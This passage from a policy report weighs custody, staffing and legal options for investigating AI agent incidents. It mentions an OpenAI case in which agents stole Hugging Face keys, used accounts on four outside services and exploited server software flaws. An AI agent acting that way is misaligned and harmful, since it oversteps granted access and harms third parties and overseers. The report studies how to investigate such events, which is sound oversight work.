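| Developer disputes the findings | A second team checks the same evidence, and the agency publishes the objection | The same | The developer controls both the evidence and what outsiders may publish |

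Central custody protects slightly better than split custody against a dishonest developer, but much worse against a thief or an official who wants the data for another purpose. Developer custody is the cheapest of the three, but it relies on the developer's honesty when the threat is the developer or such an official.

### Staff, delay and complexity

The greatest need would be for investigators. In their six days on site, Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the team to check fully. The team did not investigate OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation.

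A complete inquiry might look more like an investigation by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator. The NTSB spent a year on a midair collision, published more than 19,000 pages of evidence and made 50 recommendations. If a serious AI case took six people six months, an agency with 24 investigators could finish eight a year. Every custodian would also need good security staff. METR hired a security lead after its near misses and plans to add a full-time engineer.

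Going to the judge could add days or weeks to a contested case. A victim can't wait that long to learn which passwords an agent has stolen, so the developer should tell the victim at once, without anyone's permission. OpenAI did this on 20 July, the day it found the Hugging Face keys.

The design would also need more custodians as the number of victims grew. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. Each of those companies could become another custodian with its own logs and deletion date, and each further division of the record would add a chance of storing something in the wrong place. For a near miss that affected nobody outside the company, a short report and a fingerprint of the log would be enough.

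### What existing rules already cover

The EU's code of practice already covers the root-cause report and the five-year retention period. California's law requires a short report but doesn't require it to be public. State data breach laws cover warnings to users, and Hugging Face promised in its July notice to contact anyone affected. The October guidance from three US agencies covers preserving evidence, but it is voluntary. Reporting a flaw to the software's maker is ordinary practice, and OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited in the internal server's software.

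None of these rules requires a sealed second copy, a shared key, a fingerprint deposited with an outsider or an independent investigation. No US body can yet fill the safety agency's role either. Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena believe no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour.

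In the meantime, a developer could set up most of the design by contract, with a storage company, a retired judge and a research group in place of the agency. This would test the procedures cheaply. But the developer could end the contract after an embarrassing report, and the research group could not compel the victim to hand over logs.
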